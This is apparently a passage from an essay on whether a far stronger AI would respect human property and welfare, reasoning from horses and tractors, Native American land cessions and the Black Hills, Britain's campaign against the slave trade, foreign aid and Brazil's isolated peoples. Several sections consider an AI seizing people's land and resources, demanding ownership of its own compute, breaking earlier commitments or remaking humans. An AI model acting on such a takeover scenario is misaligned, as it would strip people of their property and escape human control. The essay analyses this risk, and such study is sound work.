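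Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to remain valuable for a different reason. They argue that pay for any task whose results can be measured will fall toward the cost of computing, even in prestigious professions, and that the scarce human contribution will be checking what AIs have done and taking responsibility for it. They think this role is unstable, because fewer people gain the experience needed to become expert checkers when AI does the junior jobs, and because today's experts help train their own replacements. A superintelligence that did not want human approval would also have no reason to pay for it.

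### Tabarrok's reasons why people are not horses

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that the comparison with horses is misleading because people differ from horses in what they can do, how they can use technology and what they own.

Tabarrok first argues that AIs and humans are imperfect substitutes. Two workers are perfect substitutes only if one is better than the other by the same factor at every task. An AI that could replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists would not be a perfect substitute for people, so people could specialize and trade with it. Engines, by contrast, were about 100 times better than horses at everything, he claims.

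The history of farming doesn't fit that claim very well. Tractors could plow long before they could cultivate growing crops, and many farmers kept horses for the jobs that tractors did badly. Tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses, which slowed the horses' decline but didn't prevent it. A superintelligence might likewise be much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. People would then have something to trade, but it might not be worth as much as the land and energy they needed.

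Tabarrok also points out that people can use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Farmers still make a good living although food has become much cheaper, because machines let each of them produce much more. This difference probably explains much of the rise in human wages since the Industrial Revolution. But a superintelligence could use the same tools, and a human operator could then earn no more than it would cost to have an AI do the job. Better technology might still raise that amount, as in Restrepo's model with automated science, but people would be better off only if the price of land and energy did not rise faster.

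His remaining reason is that humans own the AIs. He expects these owners to spend much of their new wealth on things other people make or do, such as health care, restaurant service and handmade luxuries. When farms mechanized, the extra income went to people, who mostly spent it on things horses couldn't provide.

This seems the best of his reasons, because owners can live on the income from their property even if their labor is worth nothing. It applies less to people who own very little. They would need to find customers among the owners or rely on a government to share the gains, for example through a universal income, which Restrepo suggests.

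Ownership would protect people from a superintelligence only if the superintelligence respected their property or people could defend it. Smith worries that AI might successfully demand ownership of the resources it runs on. Tabarrok considers other ways his argument could fail, such as expensive robots that replace human workers without making society much richer, or virtual worlds in which people spend most of their income on status goods made by AIs. He does not discuss an AI that takes what people own, although people have often taken property from one another, as settlers took Native American land.

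## Native American land treaties, 1790 to 1890

The young United States bought land from Native American nations mainly because fighting them was expensive. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that the land "can be had by purchase at less expense" than by war. Secretary of War Henry Knox repeated the advice in 1790. Native forces heavily defeated two American expeditions, one that year and one the next. The law professor Eric Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) that colonists and later Americans consistently chose the least expensive way of getting land.

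By 1890, Native nations had lost nearly all the land they held in 1790. In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) studied 1,855 present-day counties where Native nations first ceded land between 1790 and 1871. At least part of the land had been ceded in half of these counties by the 1820s and in three-quarters by the 1840s. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Native peoples had once been among the tallest and best-off in the world, but they became one of the poorest groups in the United States.

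### Buying land or fighting for it

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) proposes that settlers compared the price of buying a tribe's land with what they would lose by taking it by force. Both sides usually do better by agreeing on a price than by fighting, but the price depends on how each would expect to fare in a war.

As a simplified example, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the tribe living on it, and a war would cost each side 10. With an even chance of winning, the settlers would expect to gain 40 from a war (half of 100, minus 10), so they would pay up to 60 for the land. The tribe would expect 20 from a war (half of 60, minus 10), so it would accept any price above 20.

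| | Least the tribe would accept | Most the settlers would pay | Price halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides respect the tribe's title | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Settlers have a 50% chance of winning | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Settlers have a 90% chance of winning | −4 | 20 | 8 |
| Settlers have a 90% chance and taxpayers cover their war costs | −4 | 10 | 3 |

The negative numbers mean the tribe would give up the land for nothing and accept a small further loss to avoid the war. Both sides prefer a sale to a war in every row. But the tribe had land worth 60 before the settlers came, and it stays at or above that baseline only if its title is respected.

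Superior force therefore lowers the price without necessarily causing a war. War breaks out only if something prevents a sale, which could be the effort of arranging a treaty. If that effort used up 20 units, a sale would still be worthwhile in the third row, where the two sides' limits are 24 apart, but not in the fourth, where they are 14 apart. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that farming tribes in the East had clear rights to land, which made bargaining easier. Plains tribes followed the bison herds, so it was harder to establish who could sell which land.

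The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If the settlers put their chances at 90 percent and the tribe puts its own at 70 percent, the tribe will want at least 32 and the settlers will offer no more than 20. Kades thinks such overconfidence caused many of the wars, and that one or two defeats usually persuaded the tribes of a region that they would lose too much by resisting further.

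Whether settlers would fight for land depends partly on its value. With a 90 percent chance of winning, they would lose on average by fighting for land worth less than about 11. This may be why Native communities in Michigan resisted removal more successfully than those in Georgia. Only 651 of about 8,000 Native people in Michigan moved west, and Carlos and colleagues suggest that settlers wanted the land there less because of its soil and climate.

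Finally, the cost of war did not restrain settlers who could get others to fight and pay for it. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a war started by a few intruders on Native land would cost other Americans "a thousand times" the value of the intruders' settlements in taxes. He thought sending troops against the intruders would be fairer and less expensive.

### Treaties, battles and the standing army

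Anderson and McChesney tested their model by comparing the number of treaties and battles in each decade. The journalist John Tierney reports, in a summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

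Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the growth of the army. The regular army had long been small, and settlers who wanted land often had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The Mexican War of 1846 to 1848 and then the Civil War left behind larger, taxpayer-funded professional forces. Professional soldiers also had their own interest in fighting. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes the two economists' description of them as people "whose personal welfare increases with warfare", even when the population as a whole loses by it.

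Anderson later estimated the size of the effect in a book on Native American economic history. He found that the Mexican War added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25, according to a review of the book, *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (Birzer, 2017). Those are large increases, since Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts the total for the century at more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes involving the army.

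It is hard to know how much of the increase was due to the army. The Mexican War also brought the United States into the Southwest and California, where it met nations it had never fought before, and the gold rush followed almost immediately. Railroads and the Homestead Act, which offered settlers free farms, came during the Civil War. In *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022) hypothesize that hard times in Europe also contributed to conflict between 1869 and 1890 by pushing out migrants. The army shrank for about a decade after 1867, though it remained much larger than before the Mexican War.

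The treaty counts are also misleading because they stop in 1871, when Congress forbade new treaties. Members of the House resented a process in which the Senate could dispose of land and the House was then asked for the money. The government kept acquiring land through statutes and presidential orders, so the lack of new treaties does not mean that every later transfer followed a battle.

Not every treaty was a voluntary sale. Kades calls the choice between raiding and trading a false dichotomy, because American negotiators used bluffs, bribes, fraud and threats to get land without a fight. In his numerical example, the two sides have 10 units to share if they avoid war. If both bargain hard, they fight, and the United States gets the 2 units that survive. If only the United States bargains hard, it gets 9 units and the tribe gets 1, which someone counting treaties would record as trade.

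### Why the terms grew worse

In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested whether military strength affected what the government paid in treaties, and concluded that the government used its superior strength to reduce the price. Anderson supervised the thesis, so it is not fully independent support for the model, but other evidence is consistent with it. Carlos and colleagues found that a county was more likely to change hands when more settlers lived in a neighboring county, even after accounting for the number of settlers in the county itself. They also cite the political scientist Arthur Spirling's analysis of 595 documents, which found that the language of land agreements grew steadily harsher over the nineteenth century.

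More settlers should have increased demand for land, and owners whose title everyone respected could have charged more. In the example, if the land's value to settlers doubled to 200, the halfway price would rise from 80 to 130 for a tribe with secure title, but only from 8 to 13 for a tribe facing settlers with a 90 percent chance of winning.

The law also weakened Native sellers. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that only the federal government could buy Native land. Kades argues that this kept the price down by stopping Americans from bidding against one another. Squatters also gained influence. Congress authorized the use of troops to remove them in 1807, but the government rarely used this power, and from 1830 Congress passed laws giving squatters the first right to buy the land they occupied.

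The model takes each side's strength as given, but disease greatly affected it. Kades cites an estimate that New England's Native population fell from 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 in 1675, and he considers disease far deadlier than violence. Carlos and colleagues note that some recent scholars think earlier writers overestimated disease's impact. Settlement also drove away game, so nearby land became less useful to the tribes that hunted on it. Such a tribe might accept a low price even from a buyer who made no threats.

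Racism affected what Americans thought they had to pay for. In an 1810 case over Georgia's right to sell Native land, a lawyer told the Supreme Court that Native people merely hunted on the land and had no concept of owning it, although many Cherokee were farmers. Georgia's governor said in 1830 that treaties were a way to get "savage people" to yield without bloodshed what civilized people already had a right to. Such beliefs help explain why concern for Native people was so weak. Still, there was some concern, and it could make a difference. *settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) presents a game-theoretic model in which settlers use violence to pay less for land, and activism on behalf of Indigenous peoples can both reduce violence and raise their compensation.

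### The Black Hills

The Black Hills of present-day South Dakota are sacred to the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux. Between 1866 and 1868, the Lakota leader Red Cloud and his allies fought and won a war to close a trail that the army had fortified through their hunting grounds. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States agreed to abandon the forts. It also set aside all of South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". No later sale of this land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it.

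In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Hills, and prospectors rushed in. The army at first tried to keep them out. In 1875 the government offered to buy the Hills for $6 million or lease them for $400,000 a year, but Sioux leaders wanted at least $70 million. President Ulysses Grant then quietly stopped the army from turning prospectors away. That winter the government ordered the Sioux living outside the reservation to report to its agencies, and sent troops after those who didn't.

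The Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's immediate command at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. Many Sioux now needed government food rations because the bison were disappearing, and in August Congress voted to withhold further rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. A commission obtained signatures from about 10 percent of the adult men. The 1868 treaty required 75 percent, but Congress took the land in an act of February 28, 1877, promising rations in return.

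The Sioux could not sue over the loss until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They filed their claim in 1923 and lost in 1942, but later won a new hearing. In 1975 the Court of Claims, which heard claims against the government, wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. On June 30, 1980, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million, the estimated 1877 value of the 7.3 million acres, plus 5 percent simple interest a year since then. The total came to about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought it to about $2.6 billion.

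The Sioux tribes refused the money because they wanted the land back and feared that accepting payment would end their claim. The award has stayed in government accounts and had grown to more than $1 billion by 2011. Much of the Black Hills is now national forest. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land there, excluding Mount Rushmore, but Congress never passed his bill. In 2012 several Sioux tribes paid about $9 million for Pe' Sla, a sacred meadow of about 1,900 acres on land the government had taken from them.

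### Why the stronger party's promise did not hold

The Sioux had enough leverage in 1868 to get good terms, but the treaty could not guarantee that they would keep that leverage. They even agreed to stop opposing the railroad being built along the Platte River, although railroads would bring more settlers and soldiers. Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how such a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several causes of war that appear different.

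Suppose a tribe and a group of settlers dispute a territory that will produce 10 units a year for the next fifty years. For the first ten years, each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war. After that, a railroad will raise the settlers' chance to 90 percent. Each side would lose 20 units in a war, and the winner would keep the territory for the rest of the fifty years.

| | Tribe receives | Settlers receive |
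|---|---|---|
| War now | 230 | 230 |
| Equal shares for fifty years | 250 | 250 |
| Tribe keeps everything for ten years, then the settlers renegotiate | At most 160 | At least 340 |

Equal shares would leave both sides better off than war. But once the railroad arrives, the settlers can expect 340 of the remaining 400 units by fighting (90 percent of 400, minus 20), so they will concede at most 60 and cannot credibly promise to keep sharing equally. Even if they give the tribe all 100 units from the first ten years, the tribe can expect at most 160 in total. It does better to fight now, although the war will destroy 40 units that the two sides could have shared.

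A smaller shift would not have this effect, because the stronger side could make up for it in advance. If the settlers' chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, they would later concede up to 180 units. The tribe could then get as much as 280 altogether, which is more than enough for a peace that both sides prefer to war.

The Sioux who signed the 1868 treaty chose peace, and within nine years they had lost most of what it gave them. Some Lakota leaders, including Sitting Bull, never signed. Continuing to fight might not have gone better for the signers, since the United States was already much more populous and could have sent a larger army. But the government later behaved much as the stronger side does in the example when the weaker side accepts peace and waits.

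The United States also had trouble controlling its own citizens. In 1851 federal agents signed 18 treaties with more than 100 California nations, under which the nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and were supposed to keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost all of the land without compensation. As Carlos and colleagues recount, one of California's senators argued that miners would invade the reservations as soon as it became profitable, and that the whole army could not drive them out. Even a government that meant to keep its word might therefore have been unable to. The army tried to guard the Black Hills for a while, but so many voters wanted the gold that it was easier for Grant to give way.

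### A richer country and harsher terms

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that US output grew about seventeenfold between 1820 and 1890. If the argument from growth applied here, Native nations should have received better terms as American wealth grew relative to their land. The Black Hills cession covered only about 0.4 percent of the land in the contiguous United States, yet the government took it in breach of a treaty less than ten years old.

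That percentage is a poor measure of what Americans would have given up by leaving the Hills alone. The Homestake Mine there eventually produced about 40 million ounces of gold, worth more than $800 million before expenses even at the nineteenth-century price. Growth elsewhere in the country made such places easier to reach and increased the number of people who wanted them. It also gave Americans less reason to fear the tribes, and so less reason to pay them. War with the tribes had been a serious threat to the indebted republic of the 1790s, but by the 1870s the country could lose Custer's command and send more troops.

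National wealth also did not satisfy the people who wanted the land. In 1820 the government's minimum price for a farm was $100 (80 acres at $1.25 an acre), when a farm worker in Massachusetts earned about $1 a day. Native land offered people who could not afford that a chance to own a farm. Average income grew less than threefold between 1820 and 1890, so most Americans still wanted much that they did not have. This makes the episode a poor test of what would happen after thousandfold growth, but it is a good reason not to assume that the people of a rich nation are content with what they have.

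The 1980 award to the Sioux gives the argument from growth some support. It came to roughly 0.004 percent of that year's national output, and the United States, by then far richer, accepted an obligation it had evaded for a century. But the Sioux won the judgment only after Congress let them sue, and they received money when they wanted land. Congress did not return any of the federal forest, although returning some of it would also have taken little from most Americans.

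### Farmland and a wider universe

A superintelligence might have less reason than the settlers to take what weaker parties need. Settlers wanted fertile land that they could farm with the tools they had, and much of it belonged to Native nations. An AI that could soon reach the resources of space might want human land less, much as settlers wanted northern Michigan less than Georgia. Until then, it might want whatever was nearby, just as Americans wanted the gold in the Black Hills although they already had gold mines in California.

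The stronger side in North America was made up of many people competing with one another, and no single person decided what they would all do. A squatter who held back from taking Native land could lose a farm to another squatter. One AI in full control would not face that pressure, though several rival AIs might.

The commitment problem carries over more directly, and a superintelligence could shift the balance of power much further than railroads did. Humans today are in the position of a tribe before the railroad arrived, except that humans would be building the superintelligence themselves. They can delay or refuse to build an AI that could later overpower them, or look for legal arrangements that would still bind it. Native nations could not stop the growth of the United States, and no American court enforced the 1868 treaty's guarantee until long after its signers had died.

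## What rich states have paid to help powerless outsiders

While the United States was taking Native land, Britain was spending money and lives to end the Atlantic slave trade. The captives could offer Britain nothing in return and could not attack it. Much the same is true of the poorest people who receive foreign aid today. Rich countries have little to gain from helping such people and little to fear from refusing, so these two cases test how much concern for others can achieve by itself, and whether it achieves more as the strong grow richer.

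### Sixty years against the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves, and the Royal Navy then spent decades trying to stop slave traders from other countries. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign cost Britain an average of about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape consider it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

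Their estimate combines several kinds of loss.

| Source of loss | Share of national income (yearly average) |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
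| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95 percent, 0.17 percentage points more than the stated total. The difference matches the row for West African exports. Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out of the total because some of those exports were supplies for slave traders, which another row already covers.

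The government paid only 0.14 percent, for patrols, diplomacy, courts and compensation. The rest was income that Britain went without and extra money that people spent on sugar. Forgone income is hard to measure, because it depends on what merchants and sailors earned after they moved into other trades. But the larger figure is the better comparison for an AI that spared humans, because the AI would also mostly be giving up what it could have gained by harming them. That makes lost profits from slavery relevant here, even though it may seem odd to count them as generosity.

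Britain took diplomatic risks too. Its searches of foreign ships soured relations with France and contributed to a war scare with the United States, and in 1850 it fought a short undeclared war against Brazil. For decades these efforts achieved little, because slavers sailed under other flags. Slavers carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade between 1811 and 1850. Brazil began enforcing its own ban in 1850, and Cuba did so in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about four-fifths of the trade.

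### Eric Williams's economic explanation

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery in Britain's Caribbean sugar colonies was already in decline and that ending it served British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up very little by abolishing it.

The trade figures make it hard to believe that Britain's slave economy was already declining before the ban. British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. In the thirty-five years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's claim of an earlier decline discredited, though some historians still defend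 his economic explanation.

Self-interest played some part. West Indian planters wanted the navy to stop slave ships bound for Cuba and Brazil, because their rivals could still import slaves and they could not. But the planters had lost their political influence by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press other countries hard, and most British people would have gained from cheaper foreign sugar. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied Parliament's votes on whether to end the patrols and found that members who supported the patrols did so mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

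### How a minority got its way

Most people in Britain already thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition discusses people who learned about the slave trade, saw it as evil and did nothing. Britain seems to have spent decades in roughly the state that Greenblatt thought unlikely for an AI, which is to care slightly about humans and never act on it.

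Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change to the Dissenters, Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting sects made up about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807. Many Dissenters believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery, and some abolitionists saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign that the punishment had begun. Dissenters also associated slavery with the aristocracy and the established church, which kept them out of universities and many public offices. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists accepted such high costs mainly because they wanted to reform England, and less because they felt obliged to help Africans.

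So fear did matter, but it was fear of God rather than of the enslaved. An AI would have a similar reason to behave well if it suspected that it was in a simulation run by someone who punished cruelty, and the weak would again depend on the strong believing in a protector nobody can see.

The Dissenters got their way because politicians needed them. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll," in which a party that doesn't much care about a moral cause adopts it to gain votes or respectability. In 1807 the aristocrats who ran Parliament wanted to look responsive to the public, and abolition was easier to concede than electoral reform. After Parliament extended the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties was usually much smaller than that, so governments found it safest to keep the navy working against the slave trade.

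Britain also persisted when other countries refused to share the burden. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that acting alone may have strengthened British resolve, because the campaign became a matter of national pride. Forethought, by contrast, expects people to leave a shared moral cause to others if they can.

The cost mattered once ordinary shoppers had to pay it. Duties protecting sugar grown in Britain's own colonies cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. A government fell in 1841 after proposing to remove them, but in 1846 Parliament began to equalize the duties. Demand for slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba jumped, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. Yet in 1850 Parliament voted down a motion to withdraw the African patrols, which took a much smaller share of national income. Britain therefore kept up the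 less expensive kind of help for longer, which gives the argument from cheapness some support, although it might have provided neither kind without the Dissenters.

### Twenty million pounds for the slave owners

In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies and to pay their owners £20 million. This was about 5.6 percent of annual national income, judging by Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt. Paying off the £20 million was expected to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years.

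The formerly enslaved people received no compensation. The law required them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for five to seven years, but another mass campaign persuaded Parliament to end the system in 1838. Most abolitionists had opposed paying the owners because they believed that nobody could rightfully own a person. Working-class radicals objected to their taxes being used to enrich planters. Parliament approved the payment largely because its upper-class members did not want to set a precedent against private property.

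Nearly two-thirds of what the government spent over the whole sixty-year campaign therefore went to slave owners. They could have obstructed emancipation because they had friends in Parliament and a legal claim that its members respected, whereas the enslaved had no vote. Freedom was worth a great deal to the people who gained it, but the cost of helping a powerless group can be a poor measure of what the group receives, because much of the money may go to people who could otherwise block the help.

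### Foreign aid and the 0.7 percent target

Foreign aid is the closest modern equivalent. In 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national income in official aid by the mid-1970s. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that compiles the official aid statistics, reports in *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* that most donors accepted the target at least as a long-term aim. By its account, the United States never committed to a specific figure.

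In 2013 Britain reached the target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, and it wrote the target into law in the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*. Its aid has since fallen below the target despite the law. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded 0.7 percent in 2025.

The figures below for 1960, 1970 and 2017 come from Development Initiatives' *Investments to End Poverty 2018* (2018), and the 1997 figure from Global Issues' *Foreign Aid for Development Assistance*. The 2025 figure is from the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), and the projections from its *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026). Changes in how the OECD counts loans make the series slightly inconsistent.

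| Year | Aid as a share of donors' national income |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Just over 0.5% |
| 1970 | 0.33% |
| 1997 | 0.22% |
| 2017 | 0.31% |
| 2025 | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

Donors did not give a larger share of their income as they grew richer. Between 1960 and 2017 their combined income rose more than sixfold after inflation, but aid only quadrupled. The Center for Global Development calculates that donors were 10 times as rich as the major recipients in 1960 and later 24 times as rich. Part of the fall in the share came from new donors who gave proportionally less. The countries that were already donors in 1970 gave the same share in 2017 as they had then, much like the fixed share for moral causes that Forethought described.

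The argument from growth would hold if donors gave a constant share of their income, because the needs of the weak stay roughly the same while total income grows. It might hold even if the share fell slowly. If aid kept quadrupling whenever income rose sixfold, a thousandfold rise in income would increase aid about 200-fold. Nineteenth-century Britain is harder to reconcile with the argument. It was far poorer than today's donors, yet by Kaufmann and Pape's estimate it gave up a share of its income almost seven times as large. If one counts only what the British government paid out, its share was 0.14 percent, lower than the 0.26 percent that today's donors give.

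Some aid also serves the donors' own interests. Many donors have strategic reasons to help Ukraine, which received $44.9 billion from donor countries and EU institutions in 2025, more than the $28.1 billion that went to all of the world's least developed countries together. Donors spent another $23 billion on refugees inside their own borders. The ONE Campaign's *Official Development Assistance* (2022), a data page last updated in 2026, finds that aid grew by about a third between 2019 and 2023, but fell by 2 percent excluding spending on Ukraine, refugees in donor countries and Covid.

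The $28.1 billion for the least developed countries was about 0.04 percent of donors' national income, not counting what reached them through bodies such as the World Bank. That percentage is some 900,000 times the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. Aid as a whole, at 0.26 percent of income, was about 5.8 million times that share. Rich societies do give strangers something, even if Arnault may not send one $77. A powerful AI that was even a thousandth as generous with the Sun's light could easily leave Earth its share.

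### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the decline. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also made cuts. Donor economies grew by 1.7 percent that year.

In June 2026 the OECD projected that aid would fall by a further 6.9 percent that year. It describes the cuts as policy choices, since aid would have risen by 1.4 percent if every donor had kept giving the same share of its income as in 2025. Many governments say they need the money for defense, but *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (Liang and Tian 2026) finds that the savings are small compared with the planned increases in military spending.

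Governments could therefore still afford to help the poor. They gave it up to save a modest amount, and they seem to have had little to fear from voters. Many people in donor countries support aid, but few base their vote on it as the Dissenters did on slavery.

Governments also did not protect the programs that save lives most cheaply. The OECD projects that aid for malaria control will fall by as much as 59.6 percent between 2024 and 2026, a much steeper drop than for aid as a whole. If low cost were enough to sustain aid, malaria prevention should have been among the last programs they cut.

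### What a few thousand dollars can do

Malaria prevention is one of the least expensive known ways to save a life. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimated the cost for a program in Nigeria in 2024 (*How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?*). The program gives young children preventive drugs during the months when malaria is most common. Each monthly course costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 courses, so $3,000 protects about 500 children for a season. GiveWell estimates that the drugs reduce malaria deaths by 46 percent during those months, when 70 percent of the year's malaria deaths occur. After adjusting for the chance that someone else would have paid, it expects $3,000 to save about one life.

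Rich countries leave a vast amount of help undone that would cost them very little. *Want to help save the most lives possible?* puts the cost of saving a life through the charities GiveWell recommends at $3,500 to $5,500. At the top of that range, saving a million lives would cost $5.5 billion, or about 0.008 percent of donor countries' national income. The cost per life would probably rise as the easiest opportunities ran out. Still, more than four million young children die in poorer countries every year, most from preventable causes, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*.

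A few committed donors can save many lives. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) says that the philanthropic funder has committed more than $1 billion on GiveWell's advice, saving over 100,000 lives by GiveWell's estimates. Governments have saved many more when they chose to. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* cites an estimate that PEPFAR, the American program against AIDS, had saved more than 25 million lives by 2024.

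*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in The Lancet Global Health, projects 9.4 million additional deaths from aid cuts by 2030 if aid keeps falling at its recent rate, with a range of 6.2 to 12.6 million, and 22.6 million if the cuts are much deeper. The research institute ISGlobal, whose researchers worked on the study, considers the 9.4 million projection closest to the current path.

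That description of the cuts seems about right. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* explains that the lower projection assumes aid falls 11 percent a year. After four years, aid would be 37 percent lower, while the OECD's figures imply a fall of 31 percent between 2024 and 2028.

The projected number of deaths is much less certain. It rests on a comparison of 93 countries in which higher aid was associated with 23 percent lower mortality, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. Countries that attract more aid may have better governments or clinics, which would make aid look more effective than it is. Some recipients will also replace part of the lost money.

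An earlier, widely quoted projection of 14 million deaths assumed that nearly all programs run by USAID, the American aid agency, would end. One of the researchers, Davide Rasella, says in Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* that newer estimates put the American reduction below 40 percent, not the 83 percent officials had announced. The OECD's later figure for all American aid, 56.9 percent, lies between the two. Even if the true toll is a tenth of the 9.4 million projected, the cuts would kill nearly a million people.

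### Why an AI might not share this concern

Despite their very different lives, British abolitionists and enslaved Africans belonged to the same species. Humans evolved in groups whose members depended on one another, which probably helps explain why other people's suffering distresses them. Religion and culture extended that feeling to people far away. The Dissenters, for example, believed that Africans were children of God who possessed reason and could be saved. An AI would have neither this evolutionary history nor this upbringing. It might acquire similar concern from human writing or deliberate training, but abolition and foreign aid are evidence only of how people act when they already care about others.

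A small minority of British people who cared intensely also used politics to force the rest to go along. A single AI that held all the power and cared about humans only slightly might have no equivalent of the Dissenters to insist that it act. A society of many AIs might include such a minority, and it might have enough power to win concessions from the others.

Finally, the abolitionists often had little respect for what Africans wanted. Kaufmann and Pape describe the abolitionists' program as cultural imperialism, because it aimed to turn Africans into pious Christians and docile, productive workers. When European powers divided up Africa in the 1880s, the naval stations Britain had acquired for its campaign became useful as ways into the interior. Soares worries that an AI with some concern for humans would remake them to suit its taste. The abolitionists could not go nearly that far,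 but they too wanted to change the people they were helping.

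## Reserves for isolated peoples

Like the abolitionists, who wanted to remake the people they were helping, Brazil's government once wanted to remake Indigenous peoples who avoided outsiders, and sent agents into the forest to win them over and settle them. It abandoned this policy of "attraction and pacification" in 1987 and has since tried to keep other people away from them. These peoples supply nothing Brazil needs and could not threaten it, so their situation is probably the closest human parallel to humanity's if a much stronger AI left us alone.

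Most isolated peoples know that others exist and choose to avoid them. *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) quotes the anthropologist Glenn Shepard, who says some groups fled during the rubber boom around 1900, when rubber barons enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples. Leaving such a group alone protects what it has now, which is often less than it had before outsiders came.

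### How many isolated peoples there are

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries. Of these, 188 are in South America, including 124 in Brazil and 28 in Peru, and eight are in Asia and the Pacific. Survival campaigns on behalf of these groups, but other counts are close to its figures. The Centro de Trabalho Indigenista (2025), a Brazilian nonprofit, reports another survey that also found 188 in South America, though the two may share sources. CIMI, a Christian missionary council, counts 119 in Brazil (Agência Brasil, 2025).

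Governments officially recognize only 60 of the 188 groups. Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, has confirmed 29 of its 115 records of isolated groups and is still studying the other 86. Often the only evidence is footprints, abandoned shelters or hunting traps. The standard of proof matters because a group that the state doesn't recognize may have no protected land. According to Survival, 36 of Brazil's groups live in places with no status as Indigenous territory.

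Survival finds that logging threatens nearly 65 percent of the 196 groups, mining more than 40 percent, drug traffickers more than 30 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent. It also warns that almost half could be wiped out within ten years. That forecast is hard to check because Survival's count has risen from 70 in 2000 mainly because of better evidence, so it doesn't show whether isolated peoples are dying out.

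### What Brazil and India forbid

Funai's statute (Câmara dos Deputados, 2022) guarantees isolated peoples their freedom and traditional activities without requiring contact. Funai does not force contact or run aid projects among them. Its field teams use satellite images, expeditions and checkpoints to look for traces of each group and watch for intruders. Where Funai has not yet marked out a permanent territory, it can temporarily restrict access.

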